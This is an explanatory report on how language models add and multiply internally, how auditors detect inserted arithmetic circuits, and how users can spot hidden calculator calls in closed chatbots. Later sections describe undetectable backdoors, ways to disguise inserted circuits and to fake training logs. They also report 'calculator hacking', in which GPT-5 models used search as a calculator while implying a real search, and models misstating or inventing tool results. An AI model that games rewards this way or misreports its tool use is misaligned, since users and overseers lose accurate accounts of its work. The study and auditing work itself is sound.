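Lindsey and colleagues chose examples that worked well, and they say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The substitute model also copies the real one imperfectly, and its design favors descriptions that use a few separate features. A smooth mechanism such as rotation might therefore look like a set of table entries. The swap from 1995 to 1998 shows that the lookup affects the answer, but it doesn't rule out a smoother process underneath.

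### Separate digits and the timing of the calculation

*Modular Arithmetic* gives a third description, in which different groups of neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds. Its main evidence comes from copying the values of these neurons from one sum into another. For example, while the model calculates 347 + 231 = 578, the researchers replace the values of its units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If those neurons handle only the units, the model should answer 573.

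In Llama 3 8B, this kind of swap produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, it worked in only 15% to 33.5% of cases. The groups are also large, averaging about 60% of the feedforward neurons per layer in Llama 3 8B, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

The paper also tested carrying by replacing the activations of the units neurons with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. This made the model more likely to answer 572, which has the new units digit but no carry. The likelihood of 582, which includes the carry, rose much less. The carry must therefore depend largely on other parts of the network.

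Several studies locate the calculation in the same part of Llama 3 8B. Nikankin and colleagues found that a probe could read the answer accurately at the last token from layer 16 of 32. *Modular Arithmetic* found its digit neurons in layers 15 to 24. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested the timing of the calculation by restricting when tokens could share information.

Researchers replaced each token's values in the first 15 layers with an average over other sums in which that token was the same, so that no token carried information about the others. In the next two layers, the last token could receive information from all the others. After that, it could no longer receive information from them. This restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the three-number sums that the full model had got right, and 85.4% of the two-number sums.

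The first half of the network therefore does little that is specific to the sum. The numbers then reach the last token over a few layers, and the remaining layers calculate the answer there. The result for sums of three numbers also suggests that the model doesn't need to add the first two at an earlier token and pass the subtotal along.

Models with one digit per token can leave part of the calculation for later tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, *Modular Arithmetic* found a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, which the model was about to write, but none for the units. A smaller group for the tens disappeared in later layers, perhaps because the model used the tens only to check for a carry.

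### A carry that varies smoothly

Carrying is easier to see in longer sums. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. As the model wrote a digit in the middle of the answer, the values in its final layer formed ten clusters, one for each digit. Within each cluster, the values separated further by the incoming carry, which was 0, 1 or 2.

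Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a smoothly varying quantity before turning it into a whole number. They calculate this quantity by adding up the columns to the right, each with a tenth of the weight of the one before. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. For the hundreds column, this gives:

1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51

The whole-number part is 1, so the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the first digit of 651.

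If the model's estimate is slightly noisy, errors should be most common when the true value is close to a whole number. Noise could easily turn 0.99 into 1.01 and produce a false carry, but it would not push 1.51 past a whole number. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in the model's errors. Probes could also recover the correct digit from the same values that led the model to write a wrong one.

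Some of the hand-coded adders use much the same method, with fixed weights that shrink tenfold from column to column. Training may have produced a solution similar to the one people designed. But the clusters and smooth paths come mainly from two-dimensional maps of the final layer, so they don't show how earlier layers produce the estimate.

### One mechanism or several?

Some of these accounts probably describe the same thing. A neuron that reads the circle with period 2 will respond to even results, so Nikankin and colleagues would say it follows a rule about even numbers. A neuron that reads the line or the circle with period 100 may respond to a range of results. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B and found that a small share of the neurons carries out most of the calculation. The helix describes the values these neurons receive, and the rules describe when they respond.

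The digit groups are also consistent with this. Among the most sensitive neurons in Llama 3 8B, *Modular Arithmetic* found one for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. The paper suggests that the narrow rules may be parts of a more organised system, but the study was small and relied on reading plots. Claude's two paths resemble the long and short waves that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL, because in both models one part estimates the size and another finds the remainder.

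The findings about attention are harder to reconcile. In GPT-2-XL, attention does most of the calculation of remainders, while in GPT-J it mostly moves the numbers and feedforward layers combine them. Both findings could be right, since the models and their training differ, but then no single description covers all language models.

The sharpest conflict is over how a model combines two digits. A model that rotates can use one operation for every pair of digits, while a model that uses a table needs training to create an entry for each pair or small group of pairs. Researchers could settle this by training a fully open model on text and sums that exclude every case of a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. A model that rotates should still find that such sums end in 5, whereas a model with a table should have no entry for them. Removing every hidden case, such as the journal citations,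 would be difficult, so the experiment is more practical with a small model and controlled text.

A model could find the tens digit by estimating the size of the whole answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to, or by adding the tens digits and then a carry. Checking which sums it gets wrong should help to tell these methods apart. A model that estimates the size should miss by 10 about equally often whatever the last digits are, while one that uses a noisy carry should make those errors mostly when the units add up to about 9 or 10. The results for Qwen3-4B fit the carry method better, but those sums were much longer than 36 + 59, and the model writes one digit per token.

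The most useful comparison would apply all these methods to one open-weight model with the same set of sums. Researchers could then remove the helix, the narrow rules and the digit neurons in turn and see whether the model gets the same problems wrong each time. The studies so far differ in their models, number lengths and fine-tuning, which makes it hard to tell whether their findings really disagree or only reflect different experiments.

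### Why multiplication is harder

Multiplication isn't always difficult for a small network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies transformers that multiply modulo a prime number. Earlier researchers had found these networks' internal values hard to interpret, but the paper shows that the networks turn multiplication into addition using discrete logarithms.

Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The number 4 is 3^4 and 5 is 3^5, so their product is 3^9. Powers of 3 repeat after six steps, so 3^9 equals 3^3, or 6. This is correct, since 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. Once the network has converted the numbers to powers, it can multiply them by adding the exponents on a circle.

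This shortcut can't supply every digit of an ordinary long product. Ordinary logarithms give its approximate size, as on a slide rule, and its last digit is easy to find, but the digits in the middle need much more work. In 347 × 286, the columns before carrying are:

| Column | Products to add | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 | 42 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 | 80 |
| Hundreds | 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 + 7 × 2 | 64 |
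| Thousands | 3 × 8 + 4 × 2 | 32 |
| Ten thousands | 3 × 2 | 6 |

After carrying, the answer is 99,242. A column in addition has only two digits however long the numbers are, and it carries at most 1. In multiplication, the middle columns contain more products as the numbers get longer. With 20-digit numbers, the fullest column contains 20 products and its total can reach 1,620 before carrying. The three-way sorting of columns that works for addition isn't enough for multiplication, because the carry can take many values.

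Combining a rough estimate with the last digit doesn't work well for large products either. The last digit identifies the answer only if the estimate is off by less than about 5. That is about 5% of the answer for 36 + 59, but only 0.005% for 347 × 286. An average error of 1.1%, like that of Qwen3.5-2B, is far too large to determine the middle digits. Long sums need the same precision, but a model can split them into columns that depend on one another only through carries of 0 or 1.

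The results for small numbers show how much the model matters. Mamidanna and colleagues used numbers from 0 to 100, with answers below 1,000.

| Model | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 96.2% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| GPT-J | 55.9% | 31.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 58.4% | 13.1% |

Llama 3 8B does nearly as well at multiplication as at addition. But these answers are small enough that a model could have memorised many of the products. Longer products are harder to memorise, and Bolton and colleagues found that small models got far fewer of them right.

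The way a model represents numbers probably contributes to its difficulty with multiplication. In GPT-J, the helix preserved 86% of the patching effect for addition but only 66% for multiplying a number by 1.5. A standard compression method did better on the multiplication task, so the model seems to use information about the number that the helix doesn't capture. FoNE, the circle-based encoding that Kreitner and colleagues analysed, also helps far more with addition than with multiplication.

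Small networks have learned to multiply despite these obstacles, using the BitTokens encoding. Writing out the steps also helps, because the model can save each partial product as text instead of fitting the whole calculation into a few layers. The perfect multiplication scores in Mohsenvand's tests therefore don't show that the models multiplied within a single forward pass.

### Do approximate rules count as calculation?

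Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models combine rules about ranges and remainders, rather than using robust algorithms or memorization. This differs from column addition, which guarantees the right answer for numbers of any length if the person follows it correctly. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 doesn't help with a ten-digit sum, and the rules can fail even on short ones. When Llama 3 8B got a problem wrong, plenty of rules still applied, but they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

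Kantamneni and Tegmark take the opposite view and see the helix as evidence that models trained on general text learn real mathematical algorithms. The rules also do more than retrieve finished sums, because they compute properties of the answer from the numbers, and those properties can determine it exactly. Some memorisation is part of ordinary arithmetic too, since people who add in columns rely on a memorised table.

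The case for calling this calculation is better, as long as the word doesn't imply a complete and reliable procedure. Changing one lookup changed the year in a citation by the right amount, and swapping the neurons for one digit often changed only that digit. A list of memorised answers wouldn't behave like this. But Krakauer and colleagues ask for a compact representation that lets an observer predict what the network will do, and only the small modular network comes close to having one. Its five frequencies account for nearly all its behaviour. For language models, the helix is a compact description of the numbers, but there is still no such description of the step that adds them. Even Llama 3.1 8B got only 98% of the 10,000 sums below 100 + 100 right, whereas a correctly applied school method would get them all right.

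## Can the weights show whether a mechanism was trained or inserted?

If tests have shown that an open-weight model adds inside its forward passes, its weights can provide strong evidence that someone inserted the adder, but only weaker evidence that nobody did. Careless insertion leaves marks that training almost never produces, but someone who knows about these marks can avoid many of them.

If an outsider might have inserted an adder into a published model, an auditor can compare the file with the developer's original. Sah recommends checking the sizes of the weight tables against the official design and checking each file's hash, a short code that changes if the file does. If the developer might have inserted the adder before release, there is no earlier version to compare, so the auditor has to look for signs of insertion in the weights.

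### Signs of hand construction

Two models show how such signs work in practice: IBM's Granite 4.2 3B with Sah's arithmetic circuits, and GPT-J, whose training text EleutherAI published.

| Possible sign of insertion | Granite with Sah's circuits | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Exact up to a fixed limit | Nearly exact up to six digits, then inactive | Only 80.5% correct on sums of numbers below 100 |
| Very sparse or regular weights | Exact zeros separate the circuits from the rest | About 1% of neurons solve 80% of problems, without such a separation |
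| Added width | 3,700 values per token, 2,560 in the original | No earlier version to compare |
| Errors unrelated to number frequency | Most of the errors that Sah traced came from rounding | More errors with rarer numbers |
| A second, older mechanism underneath | Yes | None found |
| Representation not shared with other models | Sah's own design | Shares its number helix with Pythia and Llama models |

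A person who builds an adder has to decide how long the numbers can be. Sah's circuits changed the model's next-token scores by exactly 0 on 500 problems with numbers of seven to ten digits. They also stayed inactive on 500 problems containing numbers with commas, such as 12,345 + 678. Commas don't make a sum harder, so a sudden drop in accuracy on those problems suggests a mechanism that checks the format first.

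Training can produce sharp limits too. Rivadeneira Quintero's trained add-on solved most sums of up to 12 digits and none of more than 20, and the trained adders in the contest run by Papailiopoulos may each accept only one input format. Someone who inserts a circuit can also change its limit, since Sah's compiler can build circuits for four, six or eight digits.

Wrong answers within the limit can help show whether a mechanism was trained or inserted. Sah traced seven errors made by an earlier version of the Granite circuits, and five were multiplications in which rounding had changed a carry. For −348 × 29, the model answered −9082 instead of −10092. The model got all five right when Sah ran it at higher numerical precision, which probably wouldn't correct mistakes that a model had learned.

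GPT-J does better with common numbers. Neither an inserted adder nor a general method learned in training should show this frequency effect, so its absence is weak evidence about a mechanism's origin. The effect can also appear in a model with an inserted adder, because the original mechanism still handles any problem that the adder doesn't.

That older mechanism is a useful sign. When Sah switched off the circuits but kept the added width, accuracy fell to 24.7% in Granite and 73.3% in Qwen, compared with 24.7% and 73.7% for the unmodified models on the same problems. The circuits had evidently been working alongside an intact, less accurate mechanism. Trained models have a different kind of redundancy, in which many overlapping rules each add a little support for the right answer. However, fine-tuning through a small add-on can also leave the old mechanism in place, and someone inserting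 a circuit could remove it.

### Sparse, regular and widened weights

Researchers have found small sets of important neurons in several trained models, including GPT-J, so such a set isn't a sign that a mechanism was inserted. Those neurons are densely connected to the rest of the network, whereas Sah's circuits sit behind blocks of exact zeros. Sah suggests searching for such blocks, for extremely large negative constants that keep a circuit switched off, and for matching pairs of opposite weights. In Qwen, for example, Sah set pairs of normalization weights to +254 and −256.

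Regular weights are less reliable evidence of hand-coding when the designer builds the regularity into the network before training. The 62-parameter trained adder on Papailiopoulos's list places its digits on an arc described by only three parameters, and several of its weight tables share values. An auditor who looked only at how tidy the weights are could easily mistake it for a hand-coded adder. A trained entry with 275 parameters is even harder to classify, because its maker produced it by mathematically compressing a trained 311-parameter network.

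Someone who inserted a circuit could try to disguise it by adding noise to its weights. The ordinary storage format already rounds each weight by up to about 0.4%, and Sah's circuits still mostly work, so small random changes to the non-zero weights might hide their round values. Larger changes are more likely to break the circuit. When Sah stored the circuit weights in a coarser 8-bit format, an error of 37.4 appeared in a value that has to be accurate to within 0.5.

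Hiding the zeros is also difficult. Sah tried rotating the circuit's values by 30 degrees so that they mixed with the model's original values. Both models then got every arithmetic problem wrong and did no better than guessing on science questions. The rotation failed because normalization multiplies each value by its own learned weight, so the values can't be mixed freely. But this was one simple disguise, and someone inserting a circuit with time to experiment might find a better one.

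An insertion also doesn't have to make the model wider. Sah also cleared space inside Granite's original 2,560 values and put the circuits there. The model still got 97.5% of the arithmetic right, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 14.3 to 1,743. More training might repair the damage, but it would also make the circuit harder to recognise, since it would probably replace many of the exact zeros with small numbers. If a developer planned the insertion from the start, the extra width would be part of the official design.

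### Representations that many models share

If a model represents numbers the way many independently trained models do, it might have learned the representation too. The strength of this evidence depends on which feature they share. Fu and colleagues found the familiar waves in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they examined, including older systems that only assign a list of values to each word. An LSTM, an older type of network, had even stronger waves of period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe couldn't read the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings.

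A simplified version of their proof shows how this can happen. Write each number as *n* = *r* + 10*m*, where *r* is the last digit, and give it this one-value embedding:

e(*n*) = A*r* + B*m*

The strength of the waves with period 10 depends only on A. If A = 1 and B = 0, all numbers that end in 7 have the value 7, so the last digit is easy to read. If A and B are both 1, the waves are just as strong, but 47 and 56 both have the value 11, so no probe can distinguish their last digits.

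Last digits that a linear probe can read are therefore a better sign of useful number knowledge than waves are. Fu and colleagues found such digits in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. But these digits don't prove that training produced the adder, because a designer can supply such features directly, as FoNE does, or build an adder that uses the ones a trained model already has. An unusual representation doesn't prove that a mechanism was inserted either, as the trained LSTM shows.

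The strongest single signs of insertion are weights of exactly zero that separate the mechanism from the rest of the network, and constants that training would be very unlikely to reach. An auditor who finds neither has to argue for training from many weaker signs together. That case is good for GPT-J, because a developer who inserted an adder would be very unlikely to choose one that fails on a fifth of two-digit sums. A model with perfect accuracy would be harder to judge.

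### Can an insertion be undetectable in principle?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) establishes a theoretical limit on what any inspection can achieve. It covers classifiers that choose between two labels, such as approving or refusing a loan. A backdoor lets anyone with a secret key reverse the classifier's decision by slightly changing an input. The paper proves two kinds of result, which differ greatly in scope.

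In one, which applies to any classifier, the dishonest trainer adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature and, if it is, determines the output. Without the key, an observer who can only submit inputs and see the outputs has no efficient way to find even one input on which the altered classifier behaves differently from the original. This result depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptography depends on the same assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature checker from someone who reads the weights.

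The other result holds even if the observer has all the weights and the training data, but they proved it only for two simple kinds of network. One of them makes its decision from the sign of this sum:

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

Here *x* is the input, the values *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random, and training sets only the output weights *w*ᵢ. The dishonest trainer runs the training correctly but draws the random values from a rigged source that contains a secret direction. Adding the key to the input moves each angle by about half a turn, which flips the sign of every cosine and therefore the decision. An observer could detect this only by telling the rigged values from genuinely random ones, which is at least as hard as lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

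The other network has one hidden layer of random ReLU units. The proof for it assumes that detecting a certain faint pattern in noisy data, a problem known as sparse PCA, is infeasible. Neither proof covers transformers or networks in which training changes all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave those cases open.

The result on undetectable backdoors doesn't carry over directly to an adder that people use. Its definition requires a backdoored model to be indistinguishable from the one that honest training would have produced, so the inputs that trigger the backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary data. Sah's circuits make Granite far more accurate on ordinary sums, so anyone who knew how well an honestly trained Granite adds could detect the change with a few dozen sums. A calculator that needed a secret key could stay hidden, but it couldn't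 explain why ordinary users get correct answers.

The origin question is how to tell an inserted adder from an equally accurate learned one, and the theorems don't establish whether an efficient test could always do this. Weights can never give complete certainty about origin, because a person could in principle type in any weights that training can produce. For example, someone could copy an adder from one trained model into another. The copied weights would look trained because training produced them, even though the second model never learned to add.

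Further training doesn't necessarily remove an inserted mechanism. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent can't change. The converted network is similar in size, with one extra layer. It corrects for a change to any single weight, so changing one weight alone has no effect on the output. Gradient descent adjusts each weight based on that effect, so it leaves them all unchanged. An auditor could detect the conversion by fine-tuning the model and noticing that the weights don't change.

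### Evidence from the training record

An auditor can learn things from training records that the final weights don't show. The simplest of these records are intermediate checkpoints. By testing each checkpoint on sums, the auditor can find the two between which the skill appeared. If the skill was trained, the weights should have changed between those two checkpoints in a way that training could produce.

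With Adam and similar optimizers, a training step rarely changes a weight by much more than the learning rate. If the learning rate is 0.0003 and there are 10,000 steps between two checkpoints, a weight can move by only about 3. If a weight went from 0 to 254 in that time, something other than training almost certainly changed it. A sudden rise in accuracy alone wouldn't be suspicious, because OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model improved greatly at addition in its short final phase of training.

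An auditor can also replay part of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a formal procedure. The developer saves intermediate weights and records which examples each stage used, along with settings such as the learning rate. A verifier then chooses some stages and runs them again. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition for a valid log:

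d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

θᵢ is one saved set of weights, xᵢ is the data used next, and g is the training procedure. The distance d between the recomputed weights and the next saved ones must be no greater than a tolerance ε. Some tolerance is necessary because different hardware produces slightly different results.

If one stage in a log of 1,000 is false, a verifier who replays 50 at random has only a 5% chance of finding it. Replaying the stage in which arithmetic appeared would work much better. A developer could still spread the insertion over many stages and keep each change below ε, or put the adder into the starting weights, so that every later stage would replay correctly. The procedure therefore requires the starting weights to come from a random source or from an earlier model with its own valid proof. The random source needs checking too, because in the white-box construction by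 Goldwasser and colleagues, the dishonest trainer changes only the random values.

Jia and colleagues designed their proof for ownership disputes, so that a developer could show it had done the work of training a model and a thief couldn't claim to own it. Their main security argument is that working backwards from the final weights to a false log takes at least as much computation as training. This offers little protection against a developer who trained the model and inserted only the arithmetic, because that developer already has an almost entirely genuine log. The developer also has the record of random choices, which the thief in their analysis lacks.

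*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) both challenge the method's security, even for its original purpose. According to the 2021 paper, faking a proof is supposed to take more work than producing an honest one, and checking a proof should take less work than producing it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports "systemic vulnerabilities" that researchers can't fully fix without a better understanding of how training works.

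Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) come closer to the question of origin in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They define a proof of training data as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. In one part of their method, the developer commits to a random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, which makes it harder to pick convenient random values afterwards.

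Another part of the method uses the fact that a model briefly overfits to examples it has just seen, predicting them better than similar ones. A verifier with the right checkpoint can therefore test whether a set of sums was in the training data at that stage. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, the method caught many kinds of cheating, including every attack then known from proof-of-learning research.

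However, the verifier needs both the checkpoint and the training examples to run this test, and a company may be unwilling to share them.

### Open weights and fully open releases

If a model comes with its training data and code, anyone with enough computing power can train it again. The new weights won't match the originals exactly unless every random choice is the same and the hardware behaves the same way. Retraining can therefore show that the published data and code can produce the skill. To test whether they produced these particular weights, an auditor can replay a stage of the original training. If retraining produces an adder, the auditor has much less reason to suspect that the original one was inserted.

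Experiments since 2025, such as those by Fu and colleagues and in *Train Once, Answer All*, change the training data, which can show cause and effect in a way that inspecting finished weights can't. An auditor doesn't always need to repeat the whole training. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, an auditor could start from the checkpoint just before the short final phase.

Even a fully open release depends on honest records, because a developer could publish a dataset that differs from the one it used. Outsiders can check the records without the developer's help by repeating part of the training, and each attempt could expose a false record. This works only if the release includes the order of the examples and the optimizer's internal values.

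When a developer releases a model's weights but keeps its training data secret, an auditor has to rely on the final weights. In the models researchers have studied most closely, such as Llama 3 8B, the weights contain approximate, overlapping rules that look much more like the product of training than of design. A hidden hand-coded adder is therefore an unlikely explanation for the arithmetic researchers traced in these models. However, the rules don't show what the models trained on. Training on ten million generated sums leaves no block of zeros or oversized constant in the weights, so an auditor may be confident that a model learned to add but unable to tell whether its developer meant to teach it.

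## Can a user tell whether a closed system called a calculator?

A user can sometimes tell that a closed system called a calculator, because the vendor's log may show the call, but nothing the user sees can prove that it didn't call one. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and training records private, so outsiders can't probe the network or look for inserted circuits. They can see only the answers, the response time, the bill and whatever log the vendor provides.

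### Between the user and the model

When someone types 7482 × 5928 into a chatbot, the question passes through several layers, starting with the vendor's choice of model. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* that a vendor that hides its system's inner workings can replace models, prompts and tools without changing what the user sees, so the same question can go to a different system from one day to the next.

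The model also receives instructions that the user didn't write. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models from April 2025, OpenAI trains them to follow system messages first, then messages from an app's developer, then the user's. A hidden system or developer message could contain an instruction to use a calculator for every sum.

Vendors also hide most of the model's written reasoning. Sun and colleagues found that o3 produced about 25 hidden reasoning tokens for every answer token, and o3-mini about 46. They list Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 among the other models whose reasoning users couldn't read. Users got a short summary instead, although Claude Opus 4 also returned the full reasoning in encrypted form.

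Models can call tools in the middle of this reasoning. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini could search the web or run Python while they worked on a problem, so a calculation could take place between two hidden steps. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic typically hide both reasoning and tool-use tokens from users but charge for them.

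What the user sees may depend on a setting. In *Has the mathematics ability of chatgpt recently been upgraded?*, a forum thread from mid-2025, a probability researcher asked whether ChatGPT does calculations itself or passes them to other software. Another user pointed to an option called "Always show code when using data analyst". With that option off, the code might be behind a small link in the conversation or in the reasoning summary.

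Businesses sometimes add a gateway, which is software that passes requests from an app to a model. LiteLLM's *Web Search Integration* describes a gateway that can send a model's search request to a different search service. In its example, the model writes several alternative queries, but the final response shows only the main one. A display can therefore leave out part of a tool call even when nobody is trying to hide it.

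### What OpenAI's interfaces show

Developers can see more than chatbot users because they use the model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. OpenAI's API matters most here because the best evidence of hidden calculator use concerns its search tool.

In OpenAI's Responses API, a developer turns on web search by listing it as a tool in the request, and the model can then search or answer without searching. Microsoft describes the same arrangement for OpenAI models on Azure. According to OpenAI's current search documentation, each search appears as a separate entry in the response. OpenAI's API reference describes similar entries for file searches and for the output of developer-supplied tools. A developer can switch all these tools off by leaving them out of the request.

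Other settings are less useful for this purpose. Turning off "external web access" limits search to stored pages but leaves the search tool on. The older Chat Completions interface offers a search model that always searches the web before it answers, so a tester has to choose a different model. In ChatGPT, web search is available on every plan and to people who haven't signed in, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*.

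The log can also be incomplete. OpenAI's documentation says a search entry will "usually (but not always)" include the query. In the forum thread *Responses API*, a developer found no query in five of ten search entries. *Web_search_call returns wrong query when multiple searches are performed* describes how another developer asked about tax changes in Austria and Romania and got two entries with the same Austrian query but different sources. If the model searched for the answer to a sum, the log might not show it.

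Settings can also fail. OpenAI's API lets developers block search results from chosen websites, but a developer reports in *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases* that blocked sites still appeared in 13 of 213 tests. This setting is separate from the one that turns search off, and the cause may be a simple bug. Still, a developer can't check from outside whether OpenAI's servers follow a setting every time.

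### The "oai-calculator" entries

One of these logs, posted in the forum thread *What is oai-calculator and why is GPT calling it often?*, revealed a calculator. A developer who used the API with web search had found an entry that looked like an ordinary search, but its query was "calculator: 1+1" and its source was "oai-calculator". The developer hadn't found this kind of source in the documentation, and it caused errors in the program that read the responses.

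The entry appeared only some of the time. When it did, it came before any other search, and a real search always followed. A second developer reported the same query but found no output from the tool. A third had seen the model call the calculator when it needed exact arithmetic, and sometimes for no obvious reason.

The entry's ID appears to contain the time of the call. Eight of its characters, read as a hexadecimal number, give 30 December 2025. The raw GPT-5 response posted in *Multiple issues using `web_search_preview` with gpt-5* supports this reading, because its ID encodes the creation time recorded elsewhere in the same response.

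OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained the entries publicly, and nobody from the company replied in the thread. Its current documentation lists live data services that search can use, labelled "oai-sports", "oai-weather" and "oai-finance". The name "oai-calculator" fits this pattern but isn't listed. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's search tool includes a calculator service, at least in some versions.

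Why a model would use it to compute 1 + 1 is less clear. The developer who started the thread guessed that the call was a connection test. The call could also be a behavior left over from training, but the thread contains no evidence for either explanation.

These reports are good evidence that a closed system can make a calculator call that is labeled as a web search. But they come from a few users, and all concern requests with search turned on. They don't show how often the calculator supplies the answer to a sum, or whether it can run when a developer hasn't enabled search.

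### Calculator hacking

In June 2026, OpenAI researchers described a similar habit in ChatGPT, which they call "calculator hacking" (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The habit first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers classify it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that training rewards but the developer didn't intend. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) also says that GPT-5.1 "learned" to use search this way.

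Williams and colleagues tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took users' conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. A third model, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When checking for calculator hacking, it could read the new model's hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer.

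| Calculator hacking | Cases per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, measured in use | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4, forecast | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4, measured in use | 35.2 |

The measured rate for GPT-5.4 was about one reply in 2,800, or 21 times the forecast. This was the largest error among the 20 categories. Assuming the rate would stay at GPT-5.2's level would have been more accurate. Williams and colleagues think the main cause was a mismatch between the test environment and the real product, probably because they generated the test replies with different software.

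If the same model can behave so differently in two environments at OpenAI, an outside tester may learn little about how it behaves in ChatGPT by testing it through the API.

The rate of 35.2 counts only cases in which the model behaved as though it had searched, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT uses a calculator. Most conversations don't require arithmetic, and the rate also leaves out any calculation the model openly did in Python. A model can also misstate what a tool returned, or invent a result and attribute it to a tool. GPT-5.4 did one or the other in 206.8 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 65.0 for GPT-5.2.

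A link between calculator hacking and the oai-calculator entries is plausible, but no source reports one. Both involve a search tool that does arithmetic, and both date from the months after GPT-5.1 appeared. However, Williams and colleagues excluded API traffic, where developers found the entries. The entries also came before real searches, whereas calculator hacking means using the tool instead of a real search.

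An outsider with a full log of tool calls might have discovered the behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. They also graded replies using the tool calls but not the hidden reasoning. Across all the misaligned behaviours they tracked, the average forecast error rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. Someone who sees only the finished answer in ChatGPT has much less evidence.

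### Tests from outside

Without a usable log, a tester has to work from the system's behaviour, for example by giving it longer and longer numbers. A calculator is about as accurate with 20 digits as with two, while small open-weight models get much worse at multiplication as the numbers grow. If accuracy falls steadily with length, the system probably isn't using a calculator for those problems. Steady accuracy is harder to interpret, because hidden written reasoning can produce it too.

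The wrong answers can be more informative. A missed carry, or two numbers lined up three places apart, suggests that the model did the calculation itself. A calculator leaves different marks. Many programs store numbers in a format that keeps only about 16 digits:

748,291,635 × 592,817,463 = 443,600,348,644,822,005

In that format, the nearest available number ends in 016 instead of 005, and a program may display it with 000 at the end. An answer that is right except for this kind of rounding would be strong evidence that ordinary software computed it. An answer without the rounding would be little evidence against that, because Python multiplies whole numbers exactly.

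A tester can also repeat the same question. The users in the 2025 forum thread asked ChatGPT several times to evaluate an expression that equals exactly 1/4, and got 0, 0.5 and 0.25. A calculator returns the same result each time it receives the same input, so a calculator probably didn't produce all three answers. But a system may call a tool in one run and skip it in the next. In rhyannonjoy's *Agent Ecosystem Testing*, an OpenAI search model skipped the search in two of three runs when asked for an unchanging fact.

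Response time can help rule out long written working. The shortest written calculations that Kreitner and colleagues recorded were 5,000 tokens long, which would take 50 seconds at 100 tokens a second. If a system multiplies two 20-digit numbers correctly in two seconds, it probably didn't write out that much working. It may have used a tool, or it may be better at internal arithmetic than any model with published results.

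Small differences in response time are much weaker evidence. Server load, routing and the amount of text all affect the delay. In the same tests by rhyannonjoy, asking a model to read more search material made replies 1.5 to 1.7 times slower. A calculator runs in a tiny fraction of a second, which would be too small to notice among these other delays.

Server load doesn't affect token counts. If the bill for a correct 40-digit product shows no hidden tokens, the model didn't write out its working, assuming the vendor counts honestly. A large count is ambiguous, since the hidden tokens could be written arithmetic, a tool call and its result, or reasoning about how to phrase the reply.

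A tester also can't easily predict how many tokens a problem should need. Sun and colleagues trained small networks to predict how long the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, would be. On mathematical problems, the predictions were within 25% of the true length only 26.8% of the time. So even if a tester expects the working to take 3,000 tokens, a reply with 500 hidden tokens doesn't prove that the system used a calculator.

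Researchers have developed better ways to check these counts, mainly to protect users from overcharging. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* estimates the number of hidden reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer alone. *CoIn* (2025) relies on an independent auditor, who checks digital fingerprints of the hidden tokens and tests whether their content is relevant to the question. It detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time, but it needs data that only the vendor has.

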